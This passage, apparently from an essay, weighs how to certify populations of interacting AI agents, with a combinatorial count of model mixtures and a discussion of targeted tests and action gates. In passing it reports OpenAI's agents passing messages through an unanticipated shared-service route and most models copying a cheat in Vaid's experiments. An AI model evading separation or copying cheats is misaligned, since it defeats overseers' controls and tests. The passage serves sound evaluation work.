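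The Hugging Face attack adds another reason, which doesn't depend on how models influence one another. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but a service connected their environments. Even a thorough test of one agent in one environment would have given it no other agents to find. The credits in California are a similar case, since a single agent's spending might have looked harmless.

An obvious objection is that no test can cover every mixture of agents. If a population has *n* agents and each can run on any of *m* models, then

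*number of mixtures = (n + m − 1)! / (n! × (m − 1)!)*

Ten agents, each running one of four models, allow 286 combinations of models, and Emergence World's towns covered five of them. With ten models to choose from, there are 92,378. These counts ignore which model plays which role. Differences between characters on the same model suggest that this matters. If it does, four models can fill ten roles in 4¹⁰ ways, or more than a million.

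Each mixture would also need about 30 runs to show that an outcome is reliable. If each run lasted 15 days, testing all 286 mixtures one after another would take about 350 years. Running worlds in parallel would shorten this, but no test can include a model that hasn't been released yet, and an agent's notes keep changing the system after the test is over.

The objection rules out certifying an agent for every possible mix of other agents, but it is less damaging to a narrower certificate. Testers don't need to try every mix if they can find the kinds of agent that cause trouble and include those, as Vaid did with a single cheater. Akkil and colleagues' platform can stage a rogue agent, a phishing attack or a sudden shortage for such tests. The tests can reveal weaknesses, but passing them doesn't rule out others.

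Action gates are even more useful because they work regardless of which models the agents run on. But a gate covers only the routes its builder knows about, and OpenAI's agents passed messages through a route that nobody had thought could be used that way. Certifying a system would therefore require inspecting its shared services, permissions and records as well as watching the agents.

Testing single models would still be worthwhile. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, while most other models often did, and a company can learn that much without simulating its whole workplace. But it can't assume that the result is permanent or holds for another task.

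A certificate would also have to list the changes that make it invalid, such as a new model, a new tool or a new way for agents to communicate. A company that controls all its agents could do this. It would have been much harder in the California village, where residents could connect agents they already used. Within four weeks, the residents had also built the agents a public forum, new memory systems and several shared worlds.
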